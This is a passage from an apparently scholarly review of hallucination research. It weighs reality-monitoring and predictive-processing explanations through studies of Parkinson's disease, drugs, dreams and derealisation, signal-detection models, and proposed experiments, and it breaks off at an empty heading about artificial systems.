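Lewy body disease, in which clumps of protein accumulate in nerve cells, covers Parkinson's disease and dementia with Lewy bodies. Up to 75% of people with Parkinson's have visual hallucinations at some point, according to *Neuropsychiatric disorders in Parkinson's disease*. These often begin as misperceptions, a sense of somebody nearby, or glimpses of something passing at the edge of vision. Later, patients may see people or animals in detail, usually in familiar places.

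Zarkali, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *Increased weighting on prior knowledge in Lewy body-associated visual hallucinations*, used two-tone images like those Teufel and colleagues showed to people at risk of psychosis. At University College London, they tested 17 patients who hallucinated, 20 patients who did not and 20 healthy people of similar age. Participants saw each image for 0.8 seconds and said whether it contained a person. They then saw the original colour pictures and judged the two-tone images again.

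| Group | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with hallucinations | 1.41 | 1.95 | 0.54 |
| Patients without hallucinations | 1.96 | 2.15 | 0.20 |
| Healthy people | 1.92 | 2.32 | 0.40 |

Patients who hallucinated benefited more from the pictures than other patients, and the benefit increased with hallucination severity (r = 0.79). The hallucinating patients' criterion did not differ from that of the other groups, so a general readiness to report seeing people probably does not explain this. Zarkali and colleagues conclude that these patients give prior knowledge more weight relative to sensory evidence, perhaps to compensate for noisier vision.

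The evidence for this is weaker than the comparison between patients suggests. The hallucinating patients gained only 0.14 more than healthy people, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in groups of this size. Much of the difference between the patient groups comes from the unusually small gain among patients without hallucinations. The hallucinating patients also started lower and had more room to improve. Zarkali and colleagues argue that this cannot explain the link with severity, but they did not adjust for starting performance, and the most severe cases may have started lowest.

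The pictures also helped mainly by reducing false reports of a person, from 23% to 16%. The experiment therefore shows that these patients use knowledge well when it is correct, but it does not explain where the wrong expectation comes from at home.

### Slow evidence and strong imagery

Several studies suggest that the sensory evidence itself is poor. They use the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence accumulates at a speed called the drift rate until it reaches a threshold for one answer or the other. According to *Neural Substrates of the Drift-Diffusion Model in Brain Disorders*, O'Callaghan and colleagues found lower drift rates and higher decision thresholds in people with Parkinson's who hallucinate. *Impaired sensory evidence accumulation and network function in Lewy body dementia* reports slower accumulation in Lewy body dementia than in Alzheimer's disease, and suggests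 that imprecise evidence can let priors influence perception too much.

An invented example shows how this could happen. A man looks at an empty chair in poor light and gathers evidence for "nobody" or "somebody". If he expects a visitor, he starts closer to deciding "somebody". The table gives the chance that he decides somebody is there.

| | No expectation | Expects a visitor |
|---|---|---|
| Normal drift rate | 12% | 36% |
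| Half the drift rate | 27% | 54% |
| Half the drift rate, twice the decision threshold | 12% | 21% |

When evidence accumulates slowly, the error rate rises, and an unchanged expectation then pushes it above one half. But these patients also have a higher decision threshold, which reduces the errors again. If slow accumulation explains their hallucinations, they presumably apply this higher threshold when an experimenter asks them a question but not when they glance at a chair. Their decisions alone are not enough to check this.

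A reality threshold that is too low should make patients notice fainter real stimuli. However, *Hallucinations and conscious access to visual inputs in Parkinson's disease* found similar visual detection thresholds in 18 patients with minor hallucinations and 16 without. This is evidence against a low reality threshold, unless weaker sensory signals happened to cancel its effect. While detecting the stimuli, the patients with hallucinations used the prefrontal cortex more and areas at the back of the brain less, which suggests that higher brain areas had a greater influence on their perception.

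The internal signal could also be too strong. In *Imagine that*, Shine, Keogh and colleagues measured mental imagery in 19 people with Parkinson's using a behavioural test, which avoids the weakness of vividness ratings. Imagery was stronger in the ten who had visual hallucinations. An earlier study, *Reality monitoring and visual hallucinations in Parkinson's disease*, compared 17 patients who hallucinated with 20 who did not and 20 controls, and concluded that the hallucinating patients' imagery appeared intact. These findings are compatible, since intact imagery can still be stronger than usual, but ten patients are too few to establish that it is stronger in those who hallucinate.

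### How patients with Lewy body disease lose insight

Insight often fades as Lewy body disease progresses, so researchers can compare patients with the same disease who do and do not recognise their hallucinations. Conti, Accinni and colleagues (2026), in *Conscious vision*, asked 32 patients how often they had known, during a hallucination, that they were hallucinating. They classed the 13 who answered "always" as aware and the 19 who answered "sometimes" or "never" as unaware. They then measured how closely activity in different brain networks rose and fell together while patients rested in a scanner.

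Connections between visual areas and a network involved in prediction errors were weaker in the unaware group, but only in the right hemisphere. Connections between visual areas and the reality-monitoring network did not differ between the groups, though they were weaker in both hemispheres in the patients as a whole than in healthy people. Conti and colleagues propose three levels, in which visual areas produce the content of the hallucination, prediction-error areas check it while it is happening, and reality monitoring judges it afterwards from memory.

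The three levels help separate the questions, but the scans give them little support. The average correlation between the two networks was about 0.01 in aware patients and −0.05 in unaware ones, so the networks were barely correlated in either group. Healthy people fell in between, at −0.02. The result would also no longer be significant after correcting for having tested both hemispheres (p = 0.078 instead of 0.039). The reality-monitoring network did not differ between the groups, but with only 13 and 19 patients, this rules out only a large difference.

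Conti and colleagues assign the insula to the prediction-error network, whereas Dijkstra and colleagues think its front part may monitor whether a signal is real. A fault in the connection between visual areas and the insula would therefore fit PRM theory about as well as predictive processing.

The behavioural difference was larger. Unaware patients averaged 7.5 out of 18 on a short test of planning and self-control, compared with 11.8 for aware patients, and they hallucinated more often. They may have lost insight because they were worse at checking their experiences against other knowledge. An earlier study of Parkinson's disease by Llebaria and colleagues, which Conti and colleagues cite, instead linked loss of insight to problems with drawing and constructing shapes, and linked having hallucinations at all to problems with frontal functions.

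### Drugs that change what people see or what they accept

Psychedelics such as LSD and psilocybin act mainly on serotonin receptors. People who take them often see surfaces ripple or geometric patterns move, and usually know that the drug is the cause. Anticholinergic drugs such as scopolamine block acetylcholine. In high doses they can make people hallucinate visitors and talk to them, often without realising that the visitors are not real.

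*Sense of reality, metacognition, and culture in schizophrenic and drug-induced hallucinations* argues that serotonergic drugs do not act mainly on metacognition, the monitoring of one's own mental states, whereas anticholinergic drugs significantly affect monitoring processes that operate below awareness. If so, serotonergic psychedelics mostly change the content of experience while monitoring works normally. *Beyond the reducing valve* describes a model of altered states with a similar division, in which one component generates images and another has an adjustable threshold for accepting them as real.

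Insight alone is poor evidence for this division, because someone who has knowingly taken LSD has good reason to doubt what she sees. Anticholinergic drugs cause confusion and memory loss as well as hallucinations, so a person who believes in an imaginary visitor may just be unable to reason about whether he is real. Predictive processing offers another explanation of these drugs' effects. If acetylcholine increases the weight of sensory evidence, blocking it should let expectations dominate perception, as they may in Charles Bonnet syndrome.

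Acetylcholine may also affect insight in Lewy body disease. In the study by Conti and colleagues, 10 of the 13 patients who were always aware that they were hallucinating took drugs that raise acetylcholine, compared with 8 of the 19 who were not always aware (p = 0.051). Doctors chose who took the drugs, so the patients taking them may have differed in other ways. A trial that measured insight as well as the number of hallucinations could test whether the drugs affect insight.

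The same chapter also examines the use of ayahuasca, a psychedelic drink, among Amazonian indigenous groups, and proposes that cultural expectations determine whether people use the metacognitive features of the experience or ignore them. Someone who takes a vision for a message from a spirit may have reality monitoring that works exactly like that of a sceptical visitor who took the same drink.

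### Dreams and sleep paralysis

Dreamers usually accept what they see, even when it is impossible. In a lucid dream, however, the dreamer's reasoning returns and she knows that she is dreaming, but the imagery continues. Patients with Charles Bonnet syndrome can likewise think clearly about a vision while they still see it.

Under PRM theory, the monitor must classify internally generated signals as external during dreams. Parts of the prefrontal cortex are less active in REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, which might explain dreamers' poor judgement. But if the monitor depended on those parts, PRM theory would seem to predict that dreams are unconscious, because under the theory a sensory state is conscious only if the monitor accepts it. The theory is therefore consistent with dreams only if the monitor relies on areas that stay active or treats strong signals as real by default.

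According to predictive processing, a sleeping brain gives little weight to the senses, so its predictions go uncorrected. This fits dreams well but is harder to reconcile with the observation that closing the eyes relieves Charles Bonnet visions. The account has to assume that a waking brain treats the darkness behind closed eyelids as strong evidence that nothing is there, while a sleeping brain gives that evidence little weight. This assumption is reasonable, since people sleep through sounds they would notice awake, but a separate measure of sensory precision in the two states would make it more convincing.

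In sleep paralysis, a person who is waking or falling asleep cannot move because the muscle paralysis of REM sleep has overlapped with wakefulness. She may see the bedroom correctly but also see a figure at the door or feel somebody pressing on her chest. Michel's pointers could produce this mixture, whereas a single switch for the whole scene could not. With pointers, the monitor labels each piece of sensory activity separately, so it might label the door correctly but mislabel the figure.

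Predictive processing explains the content of hallucinations in sleep paralysis better than reality monitoring does. The person cannot move, finds it hard to breathe and is frightened, and an attacker holding her down would account for all three. This may be why people so often hallucinate an intruder. Someone who has learned about sleep paralysis may recognise an episode while it is happening and still see the figure.

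### When real things seem unreal

People with derealisation often say that the world looks faded, foggy or flat. If the brain uses vividness to judge whether an experience is real, a loss of vividness could explain why their surroundings feel unreal. Kusztor, Mulay and colleagues (2025) tested this online with people from the general population in *Lifting the veil*. About 15% of participants scored at least 60 out of 220 for current symptoms, well above the average of about 39 that an earlier study found in patients with depersonalisation disorder.

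In the first experiment, 200 participants rated how real a set of pictures looked compared with what they usually saw. The pictures showed flowers, rooms, landscapes and people, with raised or lowered colour saturation or contrast. In the second, 125 participants used a slider to adjust pictures until they matched everyday experience. If derealisation made the world look duller, people with stronger symptoms should have rated or adjusted the pictures differently.

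Derealisation scores hardly predicted people's ratings or slider settings. A model without the scores fitted the ratings better than a model with them, by a factor of about 1,360 for saturation and 130 for contrast. For the slider settings, the factors were about 16 and 15. Whatever their symptoms, people tended to choose pictures with somewhat more saturation and contrast than the originals. Kusztor and colleagues conclude that reports of faded vision reflect how people interpret their experience, not a change in perception.

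The result does not rule out every perceptual change. If everything looks faded to someone, the picture on the screen does too. If her idea of normal has also faded, the two effects cancel and her settings look ordinary. The researchers consider this unlikely because people with derealisation notice that something has changed, but it may apply to those who have had symptoms for years.

Derealisation may still have a small effect on the ratings. People with stronger symptoms rated pictures as slightly less real at every level of saturation and contrast, although the estimates from the two samples (−0.22 and −0.20) were each only just compatible with zero. If the samples are independent, the combined estimate is −0.21, with an interval from about −0.38 to −0.04. Kusztor and colleagues had said in advance that lower ratings across all levels would suggest a change in metacognition, and a small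 shift of this kind would fit that prediction.

PRM theory has difficulty explaining derealisation. A person with derealisation can see a street clearly and find her way along it, yet it seems strange to her. If the monitor classified the street as internally generated, she should experience it as imagery, and if it classified the street as noise, she should not see it at all. The theory could be extended so that the monitor accepts signals with varying degrees of confidence, but it must then explain why low confidence makes a street seem strange and not just faint or uncertain.

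### Why patients can see a figure and know that it is not there

A man with Charles Bonnet syndrome sees a row of small figures crossing his carpet. According to PRM theory, he sees them clearly and feels inclined to believe in them because his monitor has marked them as part of the present world. He can still decide that they are not there, because the mark is separate from belief. He knows that his eyes are damaged, he feels only carpet when he reaches out, and his wife doesn't see the figures.

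This explains how insight is possible but not why a patient with psychosis so often lacks it. Vin and colleagues suggest that Charles Bonnet syndrome affects only the early stages of vision and may leave the areas for reality monitoring relatively intact. But an intact ability to separate internal from external signals should have stopped the figures from looking external. The suggestion works only if there are at least two abilities, an automatic one that fails to identify the visions as internal and a slower one that uses other knowledge. Conti's levels make a similar distinction.

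Some of the difference in insight may come from the hallucinations themselves. A miniature procession is implausible and easy to check by touch, whereas a voice through the wall is plausible and hard to check, because real neighbours talk and the hearer cannot normally see them. It would be fairer to compare patients with psychosis and patients with eye disease who see similar things, such as an ordinary person standing in the room.

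In the predictive account, visual areas estimate that a row of figures is present while higher levels of the brain hold the belief that the room is empty. But higher levels are supposed to correct lower ones. A person could therefore know the figures are unreal and still see them only if the belief reached vision through a weak low-level prior, which leaves even a very strong belief with little influence, as the earlier calculation showed. This weak connection is hard to reconcile with the claim that strong expectations from higher levels cause the visions, unless those expectations come from somewhere other than the person's beliefs.

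Drori, Bar-Tal and colleagues (2020), in *UnReal?*, apply the predictive answer to the feeling of reality. They propose that people judge an experience as less real the more it conflicts with their model of the world, so a pink elephant should seem less real than a grey one. In their virtual-reality experiment, 15 healthy people rated a room as less real when the researchers tilted it, stretched it, made it grainy or changed the viewing height. Among 15 others, those who were worse at detecting such changes reported more early signs of psychosis. That group is very small, and the experiment tested distortions of a room, not the presence of an extra figure.

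Philosophers use "phenomenal force" for the way perception seems to assure us that things are as they appear. In *A metacognitive account of phenomenal force*, Teng argues that this feeling of reality is separate from perception, like the feeling of knowing an answer before one can recall it, whereas many philosophers treat it as part of seeing. On this account, an automatic monitoring process produces the feeling when an experience seems to come from the outside world. The cues are that the experience is detailed, takes little mental effort and is fluent, meaning that the brain processes it easily.

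In this account, the feeling can be missing from perception and present in imagination. Teng suggests that it may be missing from perception in derealisation, because experiments by Guralnik and colleagues found that people with the disorder process information more slowly and cope less well with visual noise, which would make their perception less fluent. The conditioned tones in the experiments by Powers and colleagues may be imagined tones that produce the feeling, since repeated exposure could have made imagining them detailed, quick and effortless. Charles Bonnet visions should also produce the feeling because they are sharp and involuntary, though believing that they are real would again be a further step.

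Teng's monitor resembles the one in PRM theory but does less. In PRM theory, the monitor's classification makes a sensory state conscious, whereas in Teng's account the experience would be conscious anyway and the monitor adds a feeling to it. This makes derealisation much easier to explain. The evidence about fluency is the account's weak point, because slow processing could result from feeling detached from the world, and many people process things slowly without the world seeming unreal.

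The philosopher Peter Fazekas has proposed that hallucinations are amplified mind-wandering. Thoughts and images often come to mind uninvited, so being involuntary does not distinguish a hallucination from a daydream. In his view, the two differ largely in sensory strength, and a stray image could become a hallucination if something intensified it enough. Overactive sensory areas could do this in both eye disease and psychosis.

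The amplification idea fits voices that repeat a person's worries better than it fits Charles Bonnet syndrome. People's minds tend to wander to their own concerns, but the typical visions in eye disease are impersonal. Vin and colleagues mention atypical cases that draw on the patient's psychological state, and describe these cases as more dreamlike than the usual sharply focused images. Amplification alone also does not explain insight, since patients disbelieve the visions even though they are extremely vivid.

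Researchers could test these accounts by asking patients with Charles Bonnet syndrome to rate separately how real each vision looked and whether they believed in it. All the accounts allow patients to be fooled more often by a vision that fits its surroundings, such as a cat on the sofa, than by an implausible one, such as a tiny procession. If the proposal by Drori and colleagues is right, the procession should also look less real, even to patients who believe in neither. If PRM theory or Teng is right, the two should look equally real as long as they are equally sharp and effortless.

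## Which explanation fits the evidence better

Both explanations need an extra assumption to account for a patient who sees a tiny procession and knows that it is unreal, and the same is true of several other findings. In the table below, an explanation "predicts" a finding that follows directly from it, "accommodates" one that follows only with an extra assumption, and "leaves out" one that it gives no reason to expect.

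| Finding | Reality monitoring | Predictive processing |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who hallucinate externalise more than other patients | Predicts | Accommodates, if the brain predicts the effects of its own speech and actions badly |
| Voice-hearers have more conditioned hallucinations | Accommodates, if the cue evokes an image that the person takes for a sound | Predicts, if priors are too strong |
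| People with schizophrenia are less susceptible to the hollow-mask illusion | Leaves out | Predicts, if priors are too weak |
| Voices have particular words, speakers and themes | Accommodates words that resemble inner speech; leaves out music and noises | Accommodates a bias towards hearing speech; leaves out why the person expects those words |
| Some people know that their hallucination is unreal | Accommodates, if a slower check still works when the automatic one fails | Accommodates, if the person's belief barely reaches perception |
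| Training can improve source judgements | Predicts that voices should then lessen, which nobody has established | Leaves out |

Each explanation best explains the finding that its supporters designed a task to detect. Bentall's prediction deserves slightly more credit, because when he and his colleagues ran their experiment, only one study had tested reality monitoring in people who hallucinate. Kot and Serper, however, had reported stronger conditioning in hallucinating patients long before Corlett and colleagues set out the strong-prior account.

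Counting rows would flatter predictive processing, because it covers the hollow mask by assuming weak priors and conditioned hallucinations by assuming strong ones.

Neither explanation accounts well for what people hallucinate. As Dolcini notes, people see similar geometric patterns under flickering light, during migraine and after taking mescaline, probably because of how the visual cortex is organised. A model of the visual cortex therefore explains these patterns better than either explanation does. The words of a hostile voice presumably depend on the person's memories, fears and relationships, which neither explanation covers.

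### Both kinds of test in the same people

According to *Measurement practices in hallucinations research*, researchers have used both memory tests of source monitoring and tests of detecting faint sounds to check the same claim about externalising. If both tests measure the same weakness, people who make more errors on one should tend to make more on the other.

Moseley, Aleman and colleagues (2021), in *Correlates of Hallucinatory Experiences in the General Population*, gave a memory test to 1,394 adults, recruited at 11 sites and online. Participants heard some words and imagined hearing others, and later had to say which were which. The 594 people tested in laboratories also listened to 72 bursts of noise, half of which contained speech, and said after each whether they had heard speech. The table shows how the results correlated with scores on a questionnaire about hallucinatory experiences.

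| Measure | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined words remembered as heard | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.07 |
| Reports of speech that was absent | 0.14 | 0.06 to 0.22 |
| Reports of speech that was present | 0.18 | 0.10 to 0.26 |
| Sensitivity to speech in noise | −0.05 | −0.13 to 0.03 |
| Adverse childhood experiences | 0.24 | 0.19 to 0.29 |

People with more hallucinatory experiences reported hearing speech more often, whether or not it was present, so they had a lower criterion for reporting it. They made no more memory errors than other people, and a further test ruled out a correlation as large as 0.1 between memory errors and hallucinatory experiences. False reports of speech were also unrelated to memory errors (correlation 0.02). In the general population, the tests do not seem to measure one shared weakness, although brief tests may be too unreliable to reveal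 a modest link.

Moseley and colleagues interpret the detection result as evidence of strong top-down influences on perception. It favours predictive processing over the memory version of reality monitoring, but a correlation of 0.14 accounts for only about 2% of the variation, and a lax reality threshold would also lower the criterion. The memory result does not refute the difference in source errors between patients who hallucinate and those who do not. Moseley and colleagues suggest that source errors may be involved only in hallucinations serious enough to need treatment.

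Childhood adversity was more closely related to hallucinatory experiences than any test score was, but was unrelated to false reports of speech (0.01). Adversity therefore probably doesn't lead to hallucinations by making people readier to hear speech in noise. Both explanations would need something more to account for its effect.

Humpston (2017), in *Predictive Processing and Source Monitoring in the Psychosis Continuum*, found nearly the reverse pattern. Healthy volunteers performed some simple actions, imagined others and watched her perform the rest. Those with more psychosis-like experiences were worse at remembering which were which, although they had no such difficulty with words. They did normally on three tests of prediction, including one in which people press back with the force they have just felt on a finger. Most people press too hard, because the brain dampens the sensations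 their own actions produce.

Humpston's and Moseley's results conflict less than they seem to, because Humpston's prediction tasks measured how people learn from errors and anticipate their own actions, not how strongly an expected sound affects hearing. Tasks that researchers group together as "predictive processing" may have little in common. Humpston also tested patients with early psychosis, but she could recruit only 10 of the 28 she had calculated she needed, so the lack of clear differences in that group is uninformative.

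### Why the same answers fit both explanations

A lower criterion could come from a strong expectation or from a lax reality threshold, and signal detection theory shows why these two causes are hard to tell apart. Suppose a listener is deciding whether a burst of noise contains a voice. The strength of her internal signal, x, varies around 0 when there is no voice and around d′ when there is one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, so her sensitivity is d′.

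The evidence for a voice, on a logarithmic scale, is d′x − d′²/2. To this she should add her expectation, which is the logarithm of P(present)/P(absent), and answer "yes" if the total is above zero. Rearranging gives the best criterion:

criterion = d′/2 + ln(P(absent)/P(present))/d′

If a listener's sensitivity (d′) is 1 and she expects a voice half the time, her criterion is 0.5. She detects 69% of real voices and reports hearing one 31% of the time when there is none. If she expects a voice 75% of the time, her criterion falls to about −0.6, and those rates rise to 95% and 73%.

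Another listener might have no particular expectation but a reality threshold permanently set at −0.6, and she would give the same proportions of answers as the first. So would a third listener with a normal threshold of 0.5 whose own imagery adds 1.1 to the signal on every trial, as in the source-mixing model. A researcher who knows only how often each listener answered "yes" cannot tell the three apart.

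The method has a well-known limit. According to *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation*, a change in criterion and a change in the internal signal are equally valid explanations of the same behaviour unless researchers can measure the signal directly.

People's expectations have roughly the effect that the formula describes. In *Prior Expectations Bias Confidence Judgments Through Parietal Alpha‐Band Modulation*, 75 people saw a cue that made a stimulus seem likely or unlikely. Their criterion, which is 0 when there is no bias and positive when they lean towards "absent", was 0.69 after a low-probability cue, 0.42 after a neutral one and −0.02 after a high-probability one. Their sensitivity did not change reliably.

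Lower sensitivity in people who hallucinate is also ambiguous evidence. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* cites several studies in which people applied a biased criterion less consistently than an unbiased one, which reduced their measured sensitivity. Someone with a strong bias could therefore appear to hear slightly worse than they do.

*Psychosis Risk is Associated with Increased Multimodal Reports of Socially Salient Content* reports that people at high risk of psychosis said "yes" to degraded faces and speech more readily than others. Participants who reported a face also had to judge its age and gender, and taking the accuracy of these judgements into account did not change the main result, so they were probably not pressing "yes" at random. However, this check does not distinguish a strong prior from a lax threshold, because somebody with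 a lax monitor would also see real faces well enough to judge their age.

### What brain scans can add

Measuring the sensory signal should help, but the usual way of analysing scans can hide the difference. Researchers often sort trials by the participant's answer and compare average brain activity between the two groups. *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness* points out that the criterion's position affects both averages. Under a lax criterion, weaker signals count as "seen", so the average falls for both seen and unseen trials.

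The table applies this to the three listeners, using only bursts without a voice. The numbers are average strengths of the internal signal.

| | She reports a voice | She reports none | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion of 0.5 | 1.14 | −0.51 | 1.65 |
| Criterion of −0.6 | 0.46 | −1.21 | 1.67 |
| Criterion of 0.5, signal raised by 1.1 | 1.56 | −0.12 | 1.67 |

The difference between trials is almost the same in every row. Powers and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their conditioning experiment. They found similar brain responses in voice-hearers and others, which would fit any of the three accounts.

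The explanations differ more in the absolute level of sensory activity they predict during a false report. Activity should be unusually weak if the criterion is lax and unusually strong if the signal is raised. Absolute activity is difficult to compare between people in functional MRI, but a researcher could compare each person's activity during false reports with their response to a faint real sound.

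Measurements of brain activity could show whether the criterion or the signal has shifted, but they would not decide between the explanations, because an expectation, a fault in reality monitoring or unusually strong imagery could have shifted either one.

### Whether the explanations are rivals

The two explanations compete if each is meant to be sufficient alone. They seem to conflict most directly over how the brain should treat its own expectations. In predictive processing, expecting a dog is a good reason to accept weak evidence of one. But Michel includes activity caused by expectation among the signals that the reality monitor should discount, because expecting a dog does not mean that one is there.

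The conflict largely disappears if the brain counts the expectation once, as a prior, and the monitor prevents the resulting sensory activity from also counting as evidence. Without the monitor, the brain would count the expectation twice, as in circular inference. On this account, a conditioned hallucination could result from an expectation that is too strong, or from a monitor that fails to discount the sensory activity produced by an expectation of normal strength.

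Other theorists treat the explanations as complementary. Rappe and Wilkinson describe four ways the brain could mishandle counterfactual hypotheses, which concern how things might be or might have been.

| Fault | Possible result |
|---|---|
| The brain takes a counterfactual hypothesis for an actual one | A hallucination or a delusion, depending on the level of the hypothesis |
| The brain cannot reach some alternatives, perhaps including the true one | Experiences or beliefs that resist evidence |
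| The brain generates too few alternatives | Surroundings that seem flat or unreal, or a relative who seems to be an impostor |
| The signs that normally mark an experience as real are abnormal | Derealisation, sometimes early in psychosis |

The proposal has an advantage over a general imbalance between priors and evidence, because a fault of this kind could affect only one part of the brain's model. A patient could then hallucinate without having delusions, and could hear absent voices while correctly seeing a mask as hollow. Rappe and Wilkinson suggest that a brain with unreliable monitoring might rely more on its senses to compensate. If so, patients with the worst monitoring should resist the hollow-mask illusion most, which would connect two otherwise unrelated rows of the first table.

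The evidence for the proposal is thin, and Rappe and Wilkinson call it speculative. They cite a 2017 study by Albacete and colleagues, in which patients with schizophrenia could identify the event that would have changed the outcome of a story but spontaneously thought of fewer alternatives. This supports the idea that patients generate too few alternatives, but not the idea that they mistake counterfactual hypotheses for facts, and a patient who generates fewer hypotheses might be expected to have fewer to mistake. Rappe and Wilkinson also don't explain how the brain keeps track of what is actual, and without that mechanism their four possible faults could fit almost any symptom.

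They also object to Bentall's focus on where an experience came from, because self-generated thoughts are often true and outside sources can mislead. For example, a woman who sees an empty bus stop and concludes that the bus has left may well be right, even though she produced that conclusion herself. Rappe (2022) argues in *Mental states and cognitive mechanisms in predictive agents* that an experience can come from outside and still seem less than real. She therefore divides the sense of reality into one marker that separates internal from external sources and others that make an external scene feel more or less real.

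Rappe and Wilkinson's account explains derealisation better than PRM theory does. It is less helpful with externalising errors, because Bentall's patients misjudged who had supplied a word, and the word was equally real either way. To explain that result, Rappe and Wilkinson would need to add ordinary source monitoring back in.

*Reconciling competing mechanisms posited to underlie auditory verbal hallucinations* links the two explanations through the sense of agency, the feeling of being the one who is doing something. It proposes that the form a hallucinated voice takes depends on whether people feel that they are doing the imagining, and that predictive processing can include this feeling. Humpston suggests instead that abnormal prediction errors disturb source monitoring. She acknowledges that her own results count against this, because her healthy volunteers made source errors but showed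 no abnormality on the prediction tasks.

She also suggests that each explanation may suit a different kind of voice. Poor monitoring of inner speech better fits voices that seem to arise from inner speech while the person's attention is turned inwards. A strong expectation better fits hypervigilance hallucinations, in which somebody listening out for danger hears a voice in a real sound such as traffic. The man who hears his neighbour's threats in the noise of the pipes would be an example. If this is right, studies that mix patients with the two kinds of voice will underestimate both effects.

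The two explanations may also answer different questions. Predictive processing describes a computation that combines expectations with evidence, while reality monitoring describes a component that decides whether a signal reflects the present world. That component needs a rule for its decisions, and the rule could be Bayesian. If so, a low threshold might be how the brain implements a strong prior, which would explain why the two are equivalent in the formula.

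The evidence does not seem to force researchers to choose between the two frameworks, but particular claims made within them still conflict. For example, one is that patients report absent voices mainly when something leads them to expect voices, and a rival is that they accept weak signals of every kind. The evidence is currently somewhat better for the claims that expectation influences hallucination-like reports in the general population and that patients who hallucinate make more externalising errors than other patients. Neither finding establishes what causes patients to hear voices.

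### What a faulty monitor would show about consciousness

Michel cites clinical findings in support of PRM theory. He takes the links between the paracingulate sulcus, reality monitoring and hallucinations as evidence that prefrontal areas could contain the monitor.

If better experiments confirmed that people hallucinate because a monitor misclassifies internal signals, they would support the existence of the monitor. But a theorist could accept the monitor and still deny, as Teng does, that its classification makes a sensory state conscious.

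Suppose, for illustration, that someone assigns a 20% probability to PRM theory, 40% to other theories that include a monitor, and 40% to theories without one. A clinical finding that is four times as likely if there is a monitor would change these probabilities to about 29%, 57% and 14%. PRM theory would gain nine points, all from the theories without a monitor, but the other theories that include one would together still be twice as likely.

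The clinical evidence also concerns a different boundary from the one in dispute. A patient who mistakes imagery for perception confuses two conscious states, but PRM theory and its rivals differ over what separates conscious states from unconscious ones. In PRM theory, that boundary lies between noise and everything else.

Other theories of consciousness can address the same symptoms. According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its systems. Alegiani (2023), in *Exploring Precision's Role in Psychosis*, discusses an account based on this theory, in which poor connections between brain areas raise the threshold for consciousness and so contribute to psychosis. She finds several problems with the account, including its emphasis on access to information, and examines how the account relates to predictive processing.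 Whatever its merits, the existence of this account means that psychotic symptoms by themselves do not favour PRM theory.

Michel's evidence bears more directly on the boundary between conscious and unconscious perception, though it comes from healthy vision. An image that special equipment keeps fixed on the retina usually fades from view. In motion-induced blindness, a bright, stationary dot disappears when a pattern moves behind it. Michel proposes that both stimuli behave like flaws in the eye, so the monitor rejects them. If he is right, the monitor affects whether people see something at all. But a workspace theorist could reply that the visual system discards these signals before they become widely available in the brain, and that why this happens is irrelevant to what makes the remaining signals conscious.

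### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The conditioning experiments used cues that led people to expect a sound. A cue that led them to expect silence would be more informative. The table shows false reports of a voice for three invented listeners, each with a sensitivity of 1. One uses the cue correctly, one gives it twice the proper weight, and one uses it correctly but has a threshold that is always 1.1 too low.

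| | Cue suggests a voice (75%) | No cue (50%) | Cue suggests silence (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical listener | 73% | 31% | 5% |
| Strong prior | 96% | 31% | Under 1% |
| Lax threshold | 96% | 73% | 31% |

A strong prior and a lax threshold give the same result when the cue suggests a voice, which is the condition researchers usually test. When the cue suggests silence, a person with a strong prior should make fewer false reports than a typical listener, and a person with a lax threshold should make more. If voice-hearers make fewer, this would be good evidence against a generally lax monitor.

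A result like the bottom row would be less decisive, because some people may expect speech in any noise. *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* mentions studies that suggest hallucination-prone people have such a general expectation. This expectation could be mathematically identical to a lax threshold. Researchers could try to weaken it by playing hundreds of noise bursts that never contain speech. False reports should then decline if they come from an expectation, but not if they come from a fixed threshold.

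The timing of the cue could show whether an expectation changes what people hear, because a cue that comes after the sound is unlikely to have affected the original sensory signal. *Stimulus expectation alters decision criterion but not sensory signal* compared cues before and after a visual stimulus and found that later cues influenced answers more. The two effects were also correlated across participants, which suggests that expectation worked through the decision in both cases. The same may not hold for voice-hearers, but the finding is a serious reason for caution about the strong-prior account. If voice-hearers' extra false reports of a tone are just as common when the checkerboard appears after the noise, it will be difficult to argue that the checkerboard made them hear one. Fewer extra reports with the later checkerboard would support a perceptual effect.

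Expectation and imagery also need testing separately in the same people. Participants could listen for a faint word after a cue, while imagining the word, with both, or with neither. In people who hallucinate, a strong prior should increase the effect of the cue, and poor reality monitoring should increase the effect of imagery. If the two faults are independent, some patients should have only one of them. The cues and instructions would have to vary unpredictably so that participants could not use one strategy for the whole session.

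Such studies must be much larger than most existing ones. According to *Measurement practices in hallucinations research*, the median clinical study in the meta-analysis by Brookwell and colleagues had 30 participants, and a sample that size gives a precise estimate only if the true correlation is around 0.70. For an 80% chance of detecting the correlation of 0.14 that Moseley and colleagues found, researchers need about 400 people. Detecting a standardized difference of 0.41 between two groups of patients takes about 93 in each.

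Graded answers would avoid some of the difficulty with "yes" and "no" answers. Duhamel, Mihali and Horga (2023), in *Effects of Hallucination Proneness and Sensory Resolution on Prior Biases*, used judgements of time intervals to separate altered priors from imprecise sensory signals in 40 healthy people. They report that hallucination-proneness was related to a limited form of bias towards prior expectations. But Buck (2025), in *Altered sensory prediction error signaling and dopamine function drive speech hallucinations*, asks whether findings from simple sensory tasks extend to hallucinations in daily life.

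A treatment trial could address that question by comparing reality-monitoring training with sessions that weaken expectations, in which patients repeatedly hear sounds that usually precede their voices and learn that a voice does not have to follow. The results would favour predictive processing if the training improved source judgements but only the patients whose expectations weakened heard fewer voices. The opposite result would favour reality monitoring. For ethical reasons, both groups would have to continue their usual treatment, which would make any effect harder to detect.

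To test PRM theory in particular, researchers could measure motion-induced blindness in people who have visual hallucinations, while they are not hallucinating. If the same monitor is behind both kinds of error and is too lax in these people, the dot should disappear less often for them than for other patients, and the difference should grow as their hallucinations get worse. Poor attention or unsteady eyes could also keep the dot visible, so researchers would need to track eye movements and sometimes remove the dot from the screen to check that participants notice.

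## What each theory implies about perception-like experience in artificial systems

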